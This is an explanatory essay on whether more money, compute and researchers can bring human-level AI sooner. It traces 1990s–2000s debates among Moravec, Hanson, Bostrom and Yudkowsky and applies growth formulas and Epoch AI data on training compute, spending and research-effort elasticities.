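# Whether effort and funding can speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and how much is known about how hard it is to build

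## What is the argument that more effort would bring human-level AI sooner?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people can. Writers in the 1990s and early 2000s often called it "human-equivalent AI". Since then, some researchers and futurists have argued that it will come sooner if governments, companies or donors put more money, computers and people into building it. Others have answered that more resources would not speed up the work, or that nobody knows how much work is needed.

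"Human-level AI" is loosely defined. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of The Uncertain Future, a forecasting website, require only that the machine be "broadly human-equivalent in its capabilities". In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, preferred something close to a test by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, under which a system must carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Even that test is open to dispute. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online study guide, describes machines that replace nearly everyone because they are cheap, although they do the job worse. It also points out that most people once worked on farms, so a test that counted only the jobs replaced would classify farm machinery as human-level AI. The choice of test can shift the date by years, because present systems match skilled people at some kinds of work and not at others.

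The inputs to building AI are researchers, computing power, data, and the money that buys them. Compute, the amount of computing used, is measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), while older texts give a machine's speed, often in MIPS (million instructions per second). Today most of the compute and data go into training runs, the long computations in which a model learns. In the 1990s, people who made the argument thought mainly of programmers and processor speed. Here, the difficulty of human-level AI means the total inputs people would need to reach it.

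### The argument and where it can fail

In September 2000 Poley (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, told a futurist e-mail list that public knowledge alone was enough for a "mega-project" to surpass human ability. He compared the position with that of the Moon programme in 1960. Ten years and some billions of dollars, perhaps hundreds of billions, would do it. Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

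1. Progress towards human-level AI depends on inputs. More research and computing per year means more progress per year.
2. People can move inputs towards AI. Programmers, chips and money have other uses, and whoever controls them can redirect them.
3. Nothing outside the builders' control fixes the date.
4. So moving inputs towards AI brings the date forward.

Suppose building human-level AI takes 4,000 researcher-years. A hundred researchers would finish in forty years and two hundred would finish in twenty, so doubling the number of researchers would bring it twenty years sooner. This is the most favourable version of the argument, and it can fail in three places.

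One is weak returns to extra inputs. Economists measure returns by elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by one per cent. The example above assumes an elasticity of 1. If it is one half, doubling the researchers makes the work go only about 1.4 times as fast and saves about twelve years instead of twenty. If it is one tenth, doubling them saves less than three years. The usual cause is a bottleneck, an input whose shortage limits progress even when the other inputs increase. Leitl (2000), replying to Poley, asked whether one year and ten times the money would do as well. He thought not, because resources speed up some developments, but only "up to a point". The bottleneck he saw was competent people. He argued that they could not be trained fast enough, and that the few who existed would end up managing hordes of less skilled staff. He also thought that some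 projects finish later when they get more resources.

The argument also fails if AI depends on an outside prerequisite that its builders cannot supply in time. Money and training can eventually widen a bottleneck, but they would not make such a prerequisite arrive sooner. If a necessary technology arrives only in year thirty-five of the forty, extra researchers can save at most five years, whether there are two hundred of them or two thousand. Leitl suggested possible prerequisites too. AI needed results from many other fields, including neuroscience, and those fields had to develop as well. He also doubted that any single site would have enough computing power by 2010. Buying hardware early would not help much, because far better hardware would be on sale a few months later. A global communications network is another possible prerequisite.

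Human-level AI may be so hard to build that extra effort would make a negligible difference, or the difficulty may be so uncertain that nobody can estimate the gain. Suppose a donor pays for 400 extra researcher-years. With a hundred people already at work, that saves four years out of 40 if the project takes 4,000 researcher-years in total, but four years out of 4,000 if it takes 400,000. A donor who doesn't know which total is closer to the truth can't tell whether the gift matters. Expert opinion has not reduced this uncertainty much. The survey medians that Open Philanthropy reported gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2024 and a 90 per cent chance by 2070.

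Poley compared building human-level AI to the Moon programme. In 1960 engineers had working rockets and understood the physics of the journey, and Poley believed that AI was at the same stage and mostly needed "quantitative extensions" of what people already knew. Atkins (2000), in *Re: Robots, but philosophers*, answered "Not on this planet" when Poley asked whether someone might have a human-level AI by 2001.

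### Bostrom on funding and hardware

A more careful version had appeared a few years earlier in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998), first written in 1997. The paper estimated the computing power of a human brain at between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12. If speeds kept doubling every twelve to eighteen months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

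Those dates apply to the fastest computers in the world, which AI researchers did not have. Bostrom thought leading AI laboratories should have brain-scale machines within ten years of the first one, or sooner if funding agencies better appreciated the potential of human-level AI. But he thought even massive extra funding would bring only a very modest increase in the speed of the fastest computers in the short term. He based this on the US government's order of a machine with twice the record speed for $94 million.

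The concern with access had some basis in history. Bostrom quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who reckoned that AI researchers had been stuck at about 1 MIPS for several decades because their budgets fell as fast as computing got cheaper, as they moved from ten-million-dollar machines in the mid-1960s to ten-thousand-dollar workstations in the late 1980s. On these figures, and if power rises in step with price, a laboratory that had kept its 1960s budget would have had around 1,000 MIPS by the late 1980s. Personal computers had only just passed 100 MIPS in 1997, so the laboratory would have been more than a decade ahead of them.

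It is less clear how much earlier hardware would have advanced AI. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed Bostrom's lower estimate of the computing power needed by 2005, within the period he had predicted, yet in 2008 he noted that general AI had still seen no major breakthrough. This is only weak evidence against his forecast, since he had allowed another decade for such computing power to reach AI laboratories. But his remark about funding agencies concerned only the hardware, and his case also needed software. For that he relied on neuroscience to work out the basic principles of the brain, which he guessed, "wildly", might take fifteen years.

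### "The Plan to Singularity"

In *Re: Singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 1999), written in September 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer on AI, predicted that the first AIs beyond human level would arrive in 2020 at the rate of progress at the time. But he thought AI was unusually easy to speed up. He argued that this required a desktop computer, a compiler and "an excellent mind", while speeding up quantum computing required a big, expensive laboratory. Volunteers could join in, and hundreds or thousands of separate efforts could combine.

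Four months later, Yudkowsky (2000) set out a route to the "Singularity" in *The Plan to Singularity*. By this he meant the creation of an intelligence smarter than any human. The plan was to build a "seed AI", a program that starts below human level and improves itself by redesigning itself. He expected it to pass through the human level quickly. He called the document an "interventionist timeline" because it described how to change the future rather than what would happen if people left it alone. His target date was 2010, or preferably 2005, which was ten to fifteen years earlier than his own default date of 2020.

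He wanted superhuman AI soon because he feared that weapons built with molecular nanotechnology, which would assemble matter atom by atom, might wipe out humanity before such an AI could prevent it. Others have wanted AI later, or not at all, because a superhuman AI might itself threaten human survival.

Yudkowsky held that a true mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic level of funding, so the work had to spread across an industry, much as the Web had grown from a few shared protocols. His supporters would first release an AI architecture as open-source software, which anyone could use, inspect and improve. At first it would help programmers write and debug code. Companies would adopt it to save money, their programmers would improve it, and they would devote more and more computing power to running it. Yudkowsky allowed about four years to start this "AI gold rush" and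 six for the rest. A central team would turn the industry's best version into the seed AI only towards the end. He rejected venture capital partly because investors would probably insist on keeping the architecture private, which would leave the project with ten full-time developers instead of one and a thousand volunteers.

He also estimated what different budgets would achieve, though he warned that all the figures were guesses, even as to the order of magnitude. Between $100,000 and $1 million would pay for one or two projects with at least two developers in total, and around $10 million would pay for full teams. With $100 million to $1 billion, his proposed institute "should definitely" reach the goal and might even do so before the nanotechnology deadline. The largest AI companies now spend many times that amount each year. He thought a couple of dozen staff could probably reach the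 goal too, given unlimited time, so the purpose of the extra money was to reach it sooner.

One of the Plan's own rules is in tension with this argument. The rule, which Yudkowsky took from Dan Clemmensen, a fellow enthusiast, is that the existing system is enough to reach the Singularity, that any modest change will hardly shift the date, and that any radical change will probably delay it through the upheaval it causes. Yudkowsky read this as a warning against getting sidetracked into politics and social reform. But a new worldwide industry built in ten years is not obviously a modest change, and he himself worried that such rapid progress could strain the economy.

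After Yudkowsky and his supporters founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a note declaring much of the Plan obsolete and the AI industry possibly unnecessary. The institute did not intend to develop its AI as open source; a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources than he had expected. He kept the older strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder. Human-level AI did not arrive by the 2010 target, but because nobody carried out the original Plan, this is poor evidence on whether such an effort would have brought it sooner.

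The reversal is better evidence of how imprecisely anyone knew the difficulty. Yudkowsky first thought the task needed an industry "distributed across the shoulders of a planet", and later thought a single private team could do it. He changed his mind because he had revised his theory of how to build the machine, without a working seed AI to show how much work it took. The two estimates also have opposite implications for a donor. Money and people largely determine the date if the task needs an industry. But if a small team with the right design is enough, the design is the scarce input, and an extra billion dollars may gain very little time.

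Yudkowsky acknowledged that the lower estimate was very uncertain. On 24 September 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) expected the whole seed AI project to cost less than a typical major corporation had spent on its Y2K projects, which repaired software that could not handle dates after 1999. Forty-one minutes later, he wrote that "expect" was probably too strong a word. He pictured using fewer resources the better he understood AI, but for all he knew the amount would rise again "thirty seconds after the project actually initiates".

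## How many years does extra spending on computing power buy?

Hans Moravec, whose history of AI hardware Bostrom quoted, argued in a 1998 article that AI improves about as fast as its researchers get faster computers, and that decades of working on 1 MIPS machines had held it back. That March, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether he meant the typical researcher's computer or the fastest one in the field. If the typical computer set the pace, funders could speed AI up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and dismissing the rest. If the fastest one did, Moravec had to show how fast it had been, and Hanson believed that some AI researchers had used machines far faster than 1 MIPS.

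Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer. He said that giving the equipment of 99 per cent of AI sites to the other 1 per cent would have multiplied the power of each remaining site a hundredfold, "about a seven year advantage". But he thought the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that even then a hundredth of the researchers would have shared a tenth of the money. Each would have had ten times as much, which at Moravec's rates is an advantage of more than three years.

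Moravec explained more convincingly why the fast machines that AI laboratories did get helped so little. A few laboratories received Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot-mapping program on one and never got more than about 40 million instructions per second (MIPS), compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. Special-purpose machines for robot vision had usually taken about five years to become usable, and by then general-purpose computers offered the same power more cheaply.

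### Moravec's four scenarios

On 28 March Moravec turned his intuition into a small model. In it, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with full support. The workstation runs at 100 MIPS in year 1, and the power available at a given price doubles every year. Human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, his estimate for the human brain. That is a million times the workstation's initial power, or about twenty doublings, so a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in about year 20, at a cost of $200 million a year. He then considered cases with fewer and fewer researchers, each with a bigger computer.

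| Researchers | Power each, Moravec's figure | AI arrives, Moravec's figure | Power each with the full $200 million | AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | year 20 | 1× | year 20 |
| 500 | 2× | year 19 | 3× | year 18.4 |
| 125 | 8× | year 17 | 15× | year 16.1 |
| 10 | 100× | year 14 | 199× | year 12.4 |

The last two columns differ from Moravec's because his scenarios leave part of the budget unspent. When he halves the number of researchers, he gives those who remain the money for the others' computers but not their salaries, so his second scenario costs only $150 million. If the whole $200 million is spent, 500 salaries take $50 million and the remaining $150 million buys each person three times the original computing power. With ten researchers, $199 million goes to hardware, which gives each person 199 times the original power. At one doubling a year, that increase is worth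 7.6 years.

The corrected arithmetic makes Hanson's suggestion look even better, but Moravec rejected it. He didn't think ten people could do enough trial and error in the time, since many contributions depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". His model doesn't account for this. In it, AI arrives by year 20 if the thousand researchers have put in 20,000 years of work, and by year 14 if the ten have put in 140.

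Hanson replied that the model needed what economists call a production function, in this case a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers make per year with machines of a given speed. The best plan could then be calculated from that formula and the number of trials AI requires. He added that if adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

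Even a crude model of how researchers produce discoveries changes the answer. Suppose the discoveries take 4,000 researcher-years, as in the earlier example, and AI arrives once both the discoveries and the hardware are ready. With 500 researchers, the discoveries take eight years, but the hardware isn't ready until year 18.4. With 125 researchers, the discoveries take 32 years, so dismissing the other 875 delays AI by twelve years. AI arrives soonest with about 235 researchers, who finish just as their hardware becomes good enough, shortly after year 17. If the discoveries take 20,000 researcher-years, dismissing anyone delays AI.

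Hanson had also questioned whether computing power was the limit at all. Moravec's evidence came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, where programs had improved along with the machines. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they needed so much processing. They chose problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, which a faster computer would not change. Moravec answered that intelligence needed both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson asked whether gathering that knowledge would also keep pace with hardware, Moravec conceded only that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, such as a few researchers suddenly being given a huge computer.

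Today's models get much of their knowledge by training on large amounts of text, so more compute now also gives them more knowledge, until the text runs out. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that the largest models will start to run short of data in 2027. He estimates that making the best use of the available compute would take about 4.5 times as much data as developers will have by 2028, and about fifteen times as much by 2031. Hanson's objection may therefore matter more for the next few years of spending than it did for the last few.

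### The time gained from a larger budget

In April 1998 another commentator, David Villa, asked Moravec why someone shouldn't put $20 million into a supercomputer for AI. Moravec thought it would take at least hundreds of millions. He contrasted the exponential growth of computing power with "the merely linear increases bought by money", and preferred to work patiently towards AI around 2020 rather than campaign for a crash project that might bring it a few years sooner.

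His comparison can be written as a formula. Let C be the compute that the ordinary budget buys today, and let that amount grow by a factor g each year. Suppose human-level AI arrives when developers can afford some larger amount, D. With the ordinary budget this takes t years, where C × g^t = D. If the budget is k times as large in every year, it takes s years, where k × C × g^s = D. Dividing one equation by the other leaves g^(t − s) = k, so

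time gained = t − s = ln k / ln g.

| Budget multiplied by | g = 1.35 | g = 2 | g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 years | 1.0 years | 0.5 years |
| 10 | 7.7 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 100 | 15.3 years | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |

Extra spending gains less time when computing power grows quickly, because the ordinary budget catches up sooner. If compute quadruples every year, the ordinary budget will buy ten times as much in twenty months, so a tenfold budget gains only twenty months. Each additional year gained multiplies the required spending by g, the annual growth factor. At g = 4, gaining two years takes 16 times the money, three years takes 64 times, and five years takes about a thousand times.

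D drops out of the formula, so if compute sets the date and growth continues at the same rate, a tenfold budget gains the same number of years whether human-level AI is close or very far away. Under these assumptions, a donor who pays for compute can estimate the gain without knowing how hard human-level AI is to build, unlike the donor who paid for 400 researcher-years. But exponential growth has to last until compute reaches the threshold, which is harder to believe if the threshold is distant.

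According to *Training compute of frontier AI models* by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of four to five a year. Much of this growth comes from increased spending. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that the cost of the largest runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, while Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much hardware performance each year. Multiplying these two factors gives compute growth of about 3.2 times a year, and a gradual move to less precise, faster arithmetic explains most of the rest.

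How many years extra spending buys therefore depends on the comparison. Spending already rises 2.4 times a year, and compared with that trend, ten times the money gains 1.7 years, and only if it stays ten times ahead. A budget that rose to ten times today's level and then stopped growing would lose its lead in 2.6 years. The gain is much larger when compared with flat budgets. Six years of growth at 2.4 times a year multiply spending by about 190. Better hardware alone would take about seventeen years to make up that difference, or about ten if one also counts the faster arithmetic. These figures assume that chips would have improved as quickly without the AI companies' orders. On that assumption, the spending so far may have bought a decade of compute growth.

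Better methods further reduce the time that extra spending gains. Epoch AI estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, with a range of twofold to sixfold. If methods kept improving at the threefold rate regardless of budget, fourfold annual growth in compute would have the effect of twelvefold growth, and spending ten times as much would gain only eleven months.

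Extra computing power also has to make models more capable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated for an earlier generation of models that increasing the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65 to about 75 per cent. A billion dollars would raise it to about 80 per cent, and a trillion to 90. Actual pass rates had already exceeded those figures, because people had found better ways of using existing models.

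### A US national project

In November 2024 a US government commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI how much compute such a project could obtain. They assumed that the government would pool the private sector's AI chips and spend the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at their peaks. Today that would be $122 billion or $244 billion a year.

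Berg and Ho's first calculation starts from Nvidia's H100 AI chip, which performs about 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second for each dollar of its price. They assumed that the project would spend $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 per cent going on hardware, and that chips would improve in performance per dollar by 30 per cent a year. Running those chips for 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, in a fast 8-bit number format, gives 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. A second calculation, based on Nvidia's sales, gives the project the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest training run at the time, which was for xAI's Grok 3. They estimated that the project would reach this scale about two years ahead of schedule.

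The formula gives nearly the same answer. Training Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If training compute grows fourfold each year from there, it will reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in the summer of 2029, about 1.6 years after the project would reach it.

Little of this gain comes from extra money. Berg and Ho noted that an Apollo-sized budget was roughly what US companies would spend on Nvidia's AI hardware anyway if sales stayed on trend. The project gets ahead mainly because one very large run uses chips that many companies would have used separately. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling existing compute would by itself make the largest project four to five times bigger. At g = 4, that is worth 1 to 1.2 years.

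Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and that the five leading developers together were using 6.1 million. Merging all five would give 3.5 times OpenAI's compute and gain about eleven months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world total at 10 to 15 per cent, so taking over every AI chip in the world would multiply OpenAI's compute by seven to ten and gain about a year and a half. But chips can be pooled only once, and pooling them would take chips away from services that about a billion people use.

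A shortage of electricity could delay such a project. Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City's average demand of 5.7 GW. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI judged that power would probably become a limit before chip manufacturing did, because the most recent US plants above 3 GW took around five years to build. Companies could add large amounts of gas or solar power sooner, but it would still take three to five years from the decision to build. A project that began in mid-2025 and had to finish by the end of 2027 would not have that much time.

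Berg and Ho thought a government could get round this. Utilities already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could direct that power to the project under the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets it put its own orders first. They estimated that the plants would cost about $8 billion, far less than the chips. A rich company could afford that too, so the government's advantage in securing power would be its legal authority.

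Extra money does less to speed up work that has to be done in sequence. Before a very large run, developers make smaller trial runs to check whether their methods still work at a larger scale, and they have to wait for each one to finish before they can use its results. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers want to be sure of the algorithm before committing so much compute to it. The same article notes that Grok 4, trained on more data than any earlier model, did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals, and that some people blamed weaker methods.

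A 500-fold increase is nearly three tenfold steps. If each step takes nine months of trials, training and analysis, the project takes 27 months and just meets its deadline. If each takes a year, it misses the deadline by six months, no matter how many chips are available. Berg and Ho acknowledged this problem but did not include it in their estimate.

The useful length of a single training run is also limited, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose the two together improve at a continuous rate r, and the run must end by a fixed date. A run of L years starts L years before that date, with technology worse by a factor of e^(−rL), so its effective size is proportional to L × e^(−rL). This is largest when L = 1/r. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.35 a year and methods by a factor of 3, r is about 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects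 the largest runs to reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to buy more chips to keep compute growing at the same pace.

### Spending and training runs in 2026

Companies now spend far more than an Apollo-sized budget without any national project. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, lists their planned capital spending for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which owns xAI. These plans total $828 billion, 3.4 times Berg and Ho's upper figure. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated that the first four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84 per cent more than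 a year earlier. Most of this money goes on AI.

The largest training runs are nevertheless close to the old trend. The largest Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies now rarely publish such numbers, but Nesov estimates that the largest model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, took about 1.3 × 10^27. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Growth of four times a year from there gives about 1.9 × 10^27 by the middle of 2026, somewhat more than Nesov's estimate. Nesov expects 2 × 10^28 in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 only in 2031, more than three years after the date Berg and Ho gave for a national project.

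The money may still have made a difference. The trend of fourfold growth a year already includes spending that more than doubles annually, so the companies have had to spend record amounts every year just to stay on it.

The money is also spread across many companies and uses rather than going into one training run. By the end of 2025, about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide. On Berg and Ho's assumptions about speed and utilisation, running all of them for 100 days would give 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP, about 85 times Nesov's figure for the largest run of 2026. OpenAI's share alone would give 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP, nine times Nesov's figure. But Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its users, and that in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. It is unclear whether this slows AI down, because the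 experiments improve the methods and the users pay for the next chips.

No single site comes close to the national project either. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, and the largest planned for the start of 2028 would have that of 3.7 million. Berg and Ho assumed 27 million for the national project. The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If it kept doubling at that rate after the start of 2028, one site would reach 27 million in the autumn of 2029, close to the date implied by the growth of training runs. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to have enough computing power for over 225 runs of GPT-4's size per month by the end of 2027. Over 100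 days, that comes to about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, less than a tenth of the national project's run.

Some of the extra money has gone into higher prices. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly cost of AI chips had risen by about 30 per cent that year. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* reports that Meta blamed component prices for part of an increase in its budget. Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. If doubling the budget raises prices by 30 per cent, it buys only about 1.5 times as much compute, and the time gained at g = 4 falls from six months to under four. Berg and Ho left out such price effects, although a sudden national project would probably cause larger ones.

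A single company can gain more than the whole field does, because it can take chips from everyone else. Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, OpenAI's president offers a modern version of Moravec's view, suggesting that if the leading developers keep improving at about the same rate, the one with the most compute will win. Having the most compute may determine who reaches human-level AI first, but it won't necessarily bring that date much closer, because moving a chip from one capable laboratory to another adds nothing to the total.

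Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and probably Anthropic have been quadrupling their compute each year while the world's total triples. At those rates, they could be using most of the world's compute within a few years. To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

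If growth slows, the same percentage increase in spending will gain more time. At g = 2, spending ten times as much would gain 3.3 years, as in Moravec's 1998 model. But AI capital spending is already close to 3 per cent of US national income, so ten times as much would be about 30 per cent, whereas Apollo spending peaked at 0.8 per cent. In Moravec's model, doubling the computing power of every AI researcher gained one year and cost an extra $100 million annually. At the same rate of growth, gaining a year would now cost about a trillion dollars annually.

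## How far does progress in methods respond to more research effort?

If extra researchers could make AI methods improve faster than the current threefold or so a year, a donor could bring human-level AI closer without buying any chips. Economists study such effects with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Others have since used it for single technologies, such as computer hardware and medicines:

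growth rate of A = c × I^λ × A^(−β)

A is the quality of the methods, for example how much a laboratory can achieve with a fixed amount of compute. I is the research effort per year, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of the rate of progress with respect to effort. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually expect a lower value because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results, an effect they call "stepping on toes". The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas once people have used up the easy ones. At β = 0.5, the same effort improves methods only half as fast once the methods are four times as good.

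Economists call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort. Over the long run, methods double in quality r times each time research effort doubles. If effort doubles every ten years, methods double in quality every five years when r is 2 and every twenty years when r is 0.5. The value r = 1 is a threshold only if AI systems rather than humans do the research, because better methods then also provide more researchers. In that case, progress keeps getting faster if r is above 1 and gradually slows down if r is below 1.

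λ matters more to a donor who wants results soon. Suppose again that a hundred researchers would need forty years to build human-level AI. At λ = 0.4, two hundred would need thirty. β doesn't affect this comparison, because both teams have to work through the same ideas and the larger team does so 1.3 times as fast.

The gain is smaller if the field is growing anyway. Suppose the number of researchers would rise by 20 per cent a year, and a donor keeps it at twice what it would otherwise be, starting now. With λ still at 0.4, a goal ten years away arrives 1.8 years sooner, one twenty years away 2.8 years sooner, and one forty years away 3.6 years sooner. The gain is always below 3.8 years, the time the field takes to double by itself. The time-gained formula gives the same kind of limit for compute.

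### Estimates from chess and other software

The best data on λ for software come from chess. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. They measured progress by how much less computing a new version needed to play as well as an old one, estimated from chess ratings. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the network of computers on which developers try out proposed changes. The best fit to 255 measurements of the program's efficiency gave a λ of about 0.39 and a β of about 0.48, so r was about 0.8. A cruder method, dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55 per cent a year) by that of testing (23 per cent), would have given an r of 2.4.

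Epoch AI used this result in *GATE* (2025), its model of how AI investment affects the economy. The model uses 0.4 for the effect of human labour on software progress and 0.35 for the effect of spending on labour input, so doubling the budget adds only about 27 per cent more research labour. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.14 for the effect of spending on software progress. Erdil and colleagues gave two reasons to expect labour to grow less than spending: heavy spending pushes up prices, and the next researcher a laboratory hires may be less productive than its average one.

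| Elasticity | Doubling speeds up progress by | A 40-year project then takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20 years |
| 0.4 (researchers) | 32% | 30.3 years |
| 0.14 (money, GATE's central value) | 10% | 36.3 years |
| 0.0625 (money, GATE's low value) | 4% | 38.3 years |

GATE starts with methods improving by 70 per cent a year and software spending of about $5 billion a year, assuming 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each. On the central estimate, doubling that spending would raise the rate of improvement to about 77 per cent a year.

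These figures rest heavily on a single chess program, and the Stockfish study did not measure labour. Each Fishtest test requires computing power as well as someone's idea, so 0.39 reflects both. Developers may also run more tests when progress looks promising, in which case progress is partly causing the testing. Erdil and colleagues acknowledged this problem but could not correct for it.

Their estimates from US economic data were even less precise. Between 1948 and 2014 the number of researchers and the country's productivity both rose so steadily that many combinations of λ and β fitted equally well, as long as their ratio was about the same. They estimated that the 67 years of data provided about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would. They could not even rule out λ = 0, which would mean that adding researchers had no effect. The Stockfish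 data were more informative because the amount of testing did not rise in step with the program's efficiency.

For four other kinds of software, including computer vision, Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by counting the people who published papers. Their middle estimates of λ ran from 1.3 to 2.1, which would mean that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. But they had only one long-run growth rate for each field, and the plausible range for computer vision was 0.3 to 6. Their starting assumption for λ, before seeing any data, already had a middle value of 1. The data narrowed the estimate of r more, to about 1.4 for computer vision, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

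### Can researchers replace compute?

AI laboratories also need computing power to test ideas. If a laboratory hires people without buying chips, the new researchers may spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1, meaning one can largely replace the other, and complements if it is below 1, meaning the scarcer one limits progress.

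The table shows total research effort when a laboratory adds researchers but keeps its compute fixed, assuming the two inputs count equally at the start.

| σ | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.5× | 4.6× | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

The top and bottom rows correspond roughly to two estimates from Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages in those years, so the laboratories should have moved strongly towards chips if chips can easily do the work of people. Whitfill and Wu compared relative prices with research compute per employee in 27 yearly observations and found that the laboratories had done so, with σ at 2.58.

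They then counted experiments instead of raw compute. An experiment close in size to the latest model takes more compute as models grow, so they divided each laboratory's research compute by its training compute to get the number of such experiments it could run. By this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to staff, and σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, hiring researchers achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

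Both estimates are fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no data on each laboratory's research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every firm and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption also holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warned that it could make the near-zero estimate badly wrong. The other estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1, when they calculated compute prices differently.

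The disagreement is about whether small experiments reveal what will work at full size. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, which suggests that research effort can substitute for compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for doubt. Some methods help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs and relatively small gains in small ones. Such a method may look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers can overlook it until someone tries it with a great deal of compute. If most improvements are like this, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow progress in methods too.

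In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) had tested for this with a statistical model that let new methods change how steeply performance rises with model size and data. They found a negligible effect and left it out of their main results. The two papers are hard to reconcile, and which is right matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to spend money on researchers' salaries or on chips.

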